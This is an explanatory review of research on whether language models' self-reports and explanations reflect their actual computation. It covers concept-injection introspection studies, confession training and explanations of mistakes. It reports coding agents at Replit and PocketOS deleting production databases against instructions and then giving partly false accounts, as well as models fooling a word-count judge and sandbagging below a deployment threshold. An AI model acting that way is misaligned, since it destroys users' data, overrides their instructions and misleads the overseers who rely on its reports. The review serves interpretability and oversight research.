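Lindsey and colleagues show the two paths for 36 + 59 in a diagram called an attribution graph. One path estimates the rough total, using a feature for adding something near 57, and the other finds the last digit, using a feature for a number ending in 9. The network runs the two paths in parallel and combines them only when it produces 95, whereas the school method carries the 1 from the ones column before adding the tens.

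The graph describes an approximation of the network, so its links are hypotheses until someone tests them in the original network. In one test, the model had to supply the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active here too. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the replaced feature helps to produce the last digit.

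There is less evidence about how the model produced its explanation. In the conversation where the model described carrying the 1, Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the answer, 95, and not from the explanation. This let them see what the explanation got wrong, but not where it came from. Their view that the model was imitating its training text is consistent with the mismatch between the explanation and the computation, but a trace starting from the word "carried" would test it more directly.

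One case also can't show how language models add in general. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates the helices for the two numbers to produce the sum. For example, on a clock face with ten digits, each digit is 36 degrees further round, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. A model that adds this way would also be wrong to say it carried the 1, but a faithful account would mention something like angles rather than a memorised table.

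Tracing sometimes supports what a model writes. In one example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the square root of 64, the intermediate step in its written reasoning. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A model asked for inverse reasoning also starts from a finished answer, so it could invent steps in the same way.

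Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Researchers also need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers can avoid some of this work by putting something known into the network and asking the model what it detects. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine Claude models released in 2024 and 2025. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations in a different conversation:

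$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $a_{\text{bread}}$ is the recorded activations, $\bar{a}$ is the average for other words, $h$ and $h'$ are one layer's activations before and after the injection, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. Another model graded the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

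Lindsey set four criteria for calling a self-report introspective:

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the state does not influence the description by way of text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state before or while reporting it, and does not simply translate the state into words.

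The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is inaccurate. A model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but may not be grounded, because the model could have learned the phrase in training.

To explain the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to output "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The sentence is true and has an internal cause, even if nothing in the model registered the state before the word came out. Asking whether there is an injection makes this shortcut harder, because stimulating the model towards "bread" does not in itself make it more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he did not identify a metacognitive representation.

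Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded most often, in about 20% of trials, when the injection was about two thirds of the way through its layers. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A positive report is therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. If half the trials contain an injection, a denial lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 44%.

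The model failed in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When "amphitheaters" was injected into a later layer, it began to deny detecting anything, wrote the word by accident, and then changed its answer. Very strong injections produced garbled text.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. Users who ask a model about its reasoning don't normally explain concept injection first, so this result may be closer to ordinary use.

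### Words put in a model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident.

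In other trials, he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled reply. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. Injecting the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled reply. The visible conversation was the same each time, so the model's answer depended on an earlier internal state. Injections worked best slightly over halfway through the network. Injections two thirds of the way through, which worked best in the detection task, had no such effect, so the two tasks probably rely on different mechanisms.

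When the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it, much as people made up reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Its claim that the word was its own did depend on its earlier internal state, so a single reply can combine a grounded statement with an invented one.

### Whether injection just makes a model say yes

A simpler explanation of the detection results is that injecting anything pushes a model towards answering yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Victor Godet that did find such a shift. In a Mistral model, injection increased the tendency to say yes about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about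 injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions closer to the original question. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In some trials, they asked the model whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, or had given it the feeling of having hands. In others, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

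For injections at many layers, the models answered yes about another model as often as about themselves, so their apparent detection there may be only a bias toward answering yes. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even in one of those settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed about the cow 16.3% of the time. Both rates were below the rate for the real question, so the bias does not account for all of the detection.

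A task without a yes-or-no answer avoids much of this problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt containing ten labelled words, and either injected a concept at one of the words or injected nothing. The model had to name the affected word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the model's output, so the model could not infer the injection from its own reply, and they did not need a judge. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six kinds of label.

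| Model | Found the injected word | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 | 88 |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and a general tendency to report an injection would not help a model find the right position. Replacing a word in the prompt with the concept word, without an injection, did not produce the same result. The figures are higher than they would be for typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. False alarms could also be very common. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

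### Detecting a disturbance without its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something has happened without identifying what it is. With injections at the best layer, the detection rate reached 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, but the rate of naming the right concept was at most 13.9% at any layer. They did not count incoherent replies, which were common with strong injections. They recorded no false alarms, though they ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

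Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the detection mechanism had passed on some information about the concept, the wrong guesses should have been related to it, just as someone with partial information about "orchid" might guess "flower".

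Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change identification without changing detection. In the standard prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." Replacing this with the injected word, such as "Bread," raised Qwen's correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. In another test, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. Correct guesses appeared later in the reply than wrong ones, which usually came after about 12 words.

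These results suggest that the model names the concept because the continuing injection pushes it towards that word. Lindsey had already called identification the less surprising part of his results, since an injected model tends to talk about the concept anyway. A success in his experiment may therefore combine a report that something is unusual with this ordinary tendency to mention the injected concept.

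One possible objection comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who stopped their injection before the question and found that the cache still held information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could affect the output without the model recognising it as the content of an injection.

Models also detect some injected concepts much more readily than others. In one Gemma model, Macar and colleagues measured a detection rate of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". The content of an injection therefore affects whether the model detects it, but the detection signal doesn't necessarily identify that content, because the signal could be the same for every concept that triggers it.

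### Disturbances caused by the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual only in the trials with an injection, so a correct yes could mean that the model detected an intervention or that it detected something odd. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities with a third kind of trial, called the gaslight condition. In these trials, the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and nobody changes the activations.

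Singh and colleagues told four open models to distinguish this from an injection, but the models often called it an injection anyway. The researchers conclude that the reports track unusual states in general. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because only Anthropic has access to those models' activations.

Some evidence suggests that not every oddity in the prompt has this effect. Lederman and Mahowald made two models appear to say "Bread." for no reason, without injecting anything, and neither model gave a false alarm. This manipulation is milder than a prompt designed to push a model towards a concept, and the experiments used different models, so the results can both be right.

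Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, a report of an internal change counts as introspection if it is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. They compare this to a program that can use the values in its memory and also obtain a description of them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size could detect injections reliably without any such description.

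The result matters for explanations of answers under either definition, because a statement like "I chose this option because of the expert's opinion" is a claim about what caused the answer. If a model can't tell whether an unusual state came from the prompt or from a researcher's intervention, its ability to detect that state gives little reason to trust its explanation of the cause.

The prompt is also a problem in the experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, because simple classifiers could predict the labels from the input alone. Some labels came from principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Ji-An and colleagues included some less prominent components because these have no obvious meaning, which should have made their labels harder for the model to guess from the text. But Singh and colleagues report similar results for these components and the most prominent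 one.

The model's failure in their test with shuffled labels does not show that it had no access to its internal states, because shuffling also produced an arbitrary direction in the activations. A model might have access to its meaningful states and still be unable to report its position along a meaningless direction, just as a person can report being hungry but not the activity of a random set of neurons.

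The labels could also be predicted from the input in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured whether Rome or the stored answer, Paris, was stronger across the layers. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the models to predict the group from labelled examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons, with accuracies of 50% to 57% against 42% to 54%, so a model could apparently predict which belief would dominate from the names alone.

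### Switching parts of the mechanism off

Behavioural tests can show that a report depends on an injection, but not how. Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model. They found a group of features in the later layers, which they call gate features, that push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. These suppress the gate features, and if they do so enough, the model answers "Yes".

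The main gate feature is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls when researchers push the activations in either of two opposite directions. This is hard to explain as a simple push towards answering yes, because reversing the direction should then push towards no. Macar and colleagues also tested pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, by injecting the difference between their patterns once in each direction. The model detected both directions for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that it rarely detected.

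The researchers then changed different parts of the network. The table gives detection rates in percent. The starting rate is lower in the refusal test because the researchers used a weaker injection.

| Change | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the gate features to their values without an injection | 39.5 | 10.1 |
| Replace the output of one layer's feed-forward network with its average without an injection | 39.0 | 24.2 |
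| Copy gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection | near 0 | up to 25.1 |
| Remove a direction linked to refusing requests | 10.8 | 63.8 |

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections, so the gates are an important cause of the reports. When Macar and colleagues made the model begin by saying that it had detected an injection, resetting the gates reduced its success rate at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are largely separate.

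Removing the refusal direction increased false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, but increased detection much more. Training may have taught the model to deny internal states, even when the model contains evidence of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in their models. In injection trials where the model answered "no", its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without an injection, before the last layers reversed this. Information in the activations may not reach the reply, as with the error signals that Gnosis reads.

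Many of the gates respond to text just before or within ordinary negative answers, so they do not seem to be specialised for self-monitoring and may belong to a general mechanism for saying no. They also depend on training. Before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. In an OLMo model with published checkpoints, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it.

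Macar and colleagues worked mainly on one model and used an approximation of part of the network to find the features. Zou and colleagues instead changed the model's own attention heads, the units in an attention layer that move information between positions. They looked for 32 heads in the middle layers that together affected whether the model reported an injection. Replacing the outputs of such heads with those from a run without an injection made all three models answer "none" more often. Copying the outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one made the models report a position more often.

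Zou and colleagues call these gate heads, but they differ from the gate features in the other study. Active gate features suppress reports of an injection, while gate heads carry the effect of the injection that leads to a report. The researchers chose the heads because changing them had the desired effect, so some effect was guaranteed. But the effect was larger than for random groups of heads from the same layers, and it carried over to new concepts and words. The researchers also chose the heads using only digits in order as labels, then used the same heads for the other kinds of label.

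In a later layer, one or two router heads helped determine which position the model reported. When Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word but redirected these heads' attention to the token after a second word, the model most often reported the second word's position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. When they combined the outputs of gate heads from an injection at one position with those of router heads from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' injection. But when they restored the gate heads to their values without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried a position.

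Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no individual attention head that was critical. The difference may come from the tasks. If Macar and colleagues injected the concept throughout the question and reply, as Lindsey did, it was already present where the model produced its answer. Zou and colleagues injected it at a single earlier word, so attention had to carry the information forward. They also changed 32 heads at once, which can reveal an effect that changing one head would miss if the other heads can partly replace it.

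Both studies show that reports of injections have internal causes that researchers can switch on and off. This is stronger evidence of grounding and internality than a correct answer alone. It does not settle whether the model represents its own state as Singh and colleagues require, because a chain of features that detects oddities and lets the model answer "yes" could work like their simple alarm. Singh and colleagues do cite the study by Macar and colleagues as a first step towards the evidence they want, which is a monitoring mechanism that researchers can distinguish from the processes it monitors.

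### Testing an explanation against the computation

A model can report an injection with very little information, such as a yes or no, one word, or one position out of ten, but to explain how it reached an answer, it has to describe which states mattered and how they combined. It could therefore pass every injection test and still wrongly say that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59.

Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation need not use the representation behind the original decision. This suggests testing a model's explanation by changing that representation. If the explanation reports on the representation, it should change in a matching way.

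While the model works out the sum, researchers could change its rough total from 92 to 94. The model should still answer 95, because that is the number near 94 that ends in 5. The researchers would then remove the change and ask the model how it got 95. As in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, any difference between the explanations given with and without the change would have to come from the cache. If the model describes carrying the 1 in both cases, its explanation does not report the rough total.

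The researchers would have to remove the change before the explanation begins, because otherwise it could influence the wording directly. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett describe a more general version of this problem, causal bypassing, in which an intervention can produce an accurate self-report without acting through the internal state the report describes. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection part of concept injection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

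Even if the explanation changed, researchers would need to run several checks. If a random change of the same size altered the explanation just as much, the model would probably be responding to a disturbance and not to the rough total. If another model could give an equally accurate explanation from the transcript, the first model would have no privileged access. Researchers could also block the model's attention to the positions where it had worked out the sum. If the explanation stayed accurate, it would have to come from the visible text or general knowledge.

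The same approach could clarify Eftekharizadeh's results with planted expert opinions, which changed many answers but rarely appeared in the explanations. Researchers could remove the expert's opinion from the cached states just before the model explains itself. If the explanation changed, the model had been using the opinion without mentioning it; otherwise, the model probably didn't use the opinion when writing the explanation.

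In his test with prefilled words, Lindsey changed the model's earlier internal state, kept the visible text the same, and found that the model changed its claim about whether it had meant to say the prefilled word. The next step would be to ask a model for the reason behind an answer and check that reason against a traced computation. Since tracing takes hours even for a short prompt, such experiments are more practical for a sum than for the long chains of thought that reasoning models write.

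## What models say about their own mistakes

Few users can trace a network's computation, and many ask "Why did you do that?" only after something has gone wrong. The model can then infer from the question that it made a mistake, and often what the mistake was. It can build a convincing explanation from that information alone.

### Explaining a wrong guess about an author

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) studied how models explain their answers, using three students' handwritten responses to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy wrote the most formal response, saying he was content with life but unsure if he was happy. A 28-year-old woman listed comforts such as a full belly and a car, and a 45-year-old man wished for season tickets to ice hockey. Six models had to match each response to an age and sex, rate their confidence,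 and name the cue they used. Random matching would get a third of the matches right on average.

In 603 sessions, Lee then gave the model the correct labels and asked what had led to its choices. A script searched each explanation for phrases in which the model blamed the text or the setup, or defended its original reasoning. It also counted explanations containing the stem "stereotyp-". The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come only from sessions where the prompt gave no background on the answers.

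| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Explanations with "stereotyp-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Only 4 of the 603 explanations attributed the mistake to the text or setup, and three of those were DeepSeek's. Yet DeepSeek's explanations were the most self-critical. In one, it wrote that it had stereotyped a grammatical slip and enthusiasm for sport as adolescent. It began by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models, and Lee concludes that a model can diagnose its mistakes fluently and still judge badly.

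The contrast with Claude is weaker than it looks, because the models had to explain their correct matches too. Based on the published accuracy figures, Claude made a mistake in at most 20 of its 96 sessions, so its 18 mentions of stereotypes could cover nearly every mistake. DeepSeek made a mistake in 39 of the 42 sessions without background. GPT-4o is a better comparison, since it was about as inaccurate and overconfident as DeepSeek but mentioned stereotypes in only two explanations. Two models can therefore do equally badly and describe it in very different terms, probably more because of the style each learned in training than because of what went wrong.

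Mentioning stereotypes also requires no knowledge of the model's internal states. Once the labels are known, anyone can see that the youngest student wrote the most formal answer. The model can also reread the cues it gave for its choices, because they are still in the conversation.

A model can take the blame for a mistake and still explain it inaccurately. In some sessions, Lee introduced the answers as coming from a community-college biology final, and Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. It stayed at 94% when Lee described them as "a written survey". The mention of the exam apparently caused some of Claude's mistakes, much as a planted hint would, so an explanation that blamed the setup would have been partly right. The script found no such explanation from Claude, but it may have missed some that mentioned the exam in other words. Readers could check this in the released transcripts.

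This is a single-author preprint about three answers on one topic in one language. Nobody checked the phrase counts against human ratings, and "stereotyp-" can appear in a sentence that isn't self-criticism. The sessions were separate, so DeepSeek could not apply its own diagnosis. Repeating the matching task in the same conversation would require new texts, because the labels for the old ones would already be there. The signed originals are lost, so other researchers can't confirm the ages. Lee also discloses that AI tools used in the study altered the answer key and invented a quotation, and reports correcting both by hand.

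### Two deleted databases

Mistakes do more damage when a model can act. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which could write code and run commands by itself. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

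When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission, panicked in response to empty queries, and violated his instructions. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data.

Evidence from outside the chat supports only part of this account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which serves real users. But the claim about recovery was wrong. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation, which said that a rollback reverses database changes, although it referred to the development environment. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while an interview with Masad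 quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

The agent may have produced a plausible guess without any information about whether a rollback would work. The guess could have been harmful if Lemkin had believed it and given up. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

The claim about panic is different because no record could confirm or refute it. A log could show that queries returned nothing just before the deletion, but not that anything like panic connected the two events. People often blame panic for mistakes made under pressure, so the word could come from general knowledge, like the description of carrying the 1. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent gave this account when pushed, so it was already responding to an accusation.

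In April 2026, a similar accident happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and other rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the founder, Jer Crane, then asked the agent to explain itself and received a written confession listing the safety rules it had violated.

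Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* quotes the agent's explanation at length. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, a copy used for testing, without verifying this or reading the documentation from Railway, the company hosting the data. It also quoted rules against guessing and running destructive commands. Gizmodo's *Claude-powered agent apparently deletes company database, debases itself further in confession* points out that these rules were apparently instructions the agent had received. If so, the agent could have copied them from its prompt, and listing them would not show that it had considered them before the deletion.

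The quoted passages describe only the agent's own failings, but Crane's account included several other causes. The agent had found an access token meant for managing web domains but also able to delete stored data. Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume as the database. Anyone trying to prevent another accident would need to know about these causes too. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

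Newer models give similar accounts. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and took the blame for destroying a database, which backups only partly restored.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failures

Neither agent had been specially trained to report failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do so. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession. The confession must list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

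A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In OpenAI's English translation, the first sentence has 11 words. The confession stated that the answer had not met the length requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

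OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance, averaged over tests designed to cause misbehaviour, that the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess. The share of violations it failed to confess would be higher, at about 9% if it broke instructions in half the tests and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination (stating made-up information as fact).

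| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

On these figures, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed after 21% of the answers that contained none. More than a fifth of its confessions were false. The figures add up to only 95.3%, and if all the missing cases were hallucinations the model did not admit, the share it admitted would fall to 84%. In 11 of the study's 12 tests, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour.

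### Why honesty might pay, and when it might not

The reward model can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it in the confession as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward on the main task. But if a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, admitting the cheating earns more whenever the model can prove it to the judge more than half the time. To do so, the model may only need to point to the line of code that fools the tests.

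They tested this idea by using the same weak judge to grade both answers and confessions in a task about sentence lengths. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it with false counts like those in the letter. But the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that an admission is easy to check because it names a particular fault, but a statement that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself. A capable model might learn which faults the judge would miss and not admit to those.

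A model also can't admit a mistake it has not detected. OpenAI says almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. In a small reproduction with a model of about 8 billion parameters, abhishuoza found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to verify its own work. The earlier trials of self-correction showed how limited that ability can be. Confession training should therefore help more with shortcuts like the false word counts than with ordinary mistakes, such as telling a user that a rollback is impossible.

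*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training would favour models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and hide it.

### Admitting what happened without explaining why

A confession mainly reports what the model did. In the letter example, the model confessed that it had tried to meet the word counts and failed. The reason appeared in its chain of thought, where it had written that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate.

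Barak and colleagues found a clearer gap in a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The test included a warning that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After confession training, the model appeared to get worse at confessing in this test. The researchers read the apparent misses and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the limit. A user would learn that the answers were wrong, but not that the model could have answered correctly.

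The researchers also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, this monitor did worse than one that read the chain of thought. The researchers note that these tests are not a natural fit, because confessions report wrongdoing, and a model can be influenced by a hint without doing anything wrong. The result still suggests that a model trained to admit violations doesn't necessarily learn to report what influenced its answers.

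The reward may partly explain this. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the reward model receives the question, the answer and the confession. It can count the words in a sentence, but it has little evidence to test a claim about why the model wrote that sentence.

### Telling a report from a guess

The Replit and PocketOS cases show that an agent can do serious damage and that its account can mislead the people trying to repair the damage. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the press covers dramatic accidents and nobody counts the occasions when an agent correctly explains a minor bug. The studies of confessions and author age do report rates, but these come from tests designed to produce mistakes, so they do not apply to everyday use either.

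For a single incident, investigators can first check the log of commands, results and opened files to see whether the PocketOS agent read Railway's documentation before the deletion. If the system saved the agent's chain of thought, they can also look for the assumption that only staging would be affected. Finding it would support the agent's explanation, although the agent might have reread that text when it wrote its confession. Claims about what is still possible, such as a rollback, need to be tested or checked with the company that runs the service.

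Asking a model to explain the same mistake several times can reveal that some of its explanations are guesses. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time it receives the same prompt. Investigators can copy the conversation up to the question and generate several explanations from that point. If one explanation cites panic and another cites a misread instruction, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence. Just as a model could always say that it carried the 1 when asked how it added two numbers, it could produce the same guess about a mistake every time.

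Investigators could also ask the model to explain a mistake it did not make, using a similar conversation where the action was correct. If it apologises and supplies a motive anyway, its explanation of the real mistake deserves less trust. This is a realistic risk, since models made false confessions in the hallucination tests.

Investigators can also give the transcript to a different model of similar ability and ask why the agent acted as it did. If that model also writes that the agent panicked, the agent's original explanation may draw only on the transcript and general knowledge. The explanation could still be right, but in that case the agent's account would add no evidence. Barak and colleagues suggest a related experiment, which they have not yet run, testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's. The two sets of transcripts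 would need to contain the same kinds of mistake, since some are much easier to spot from the text than others.
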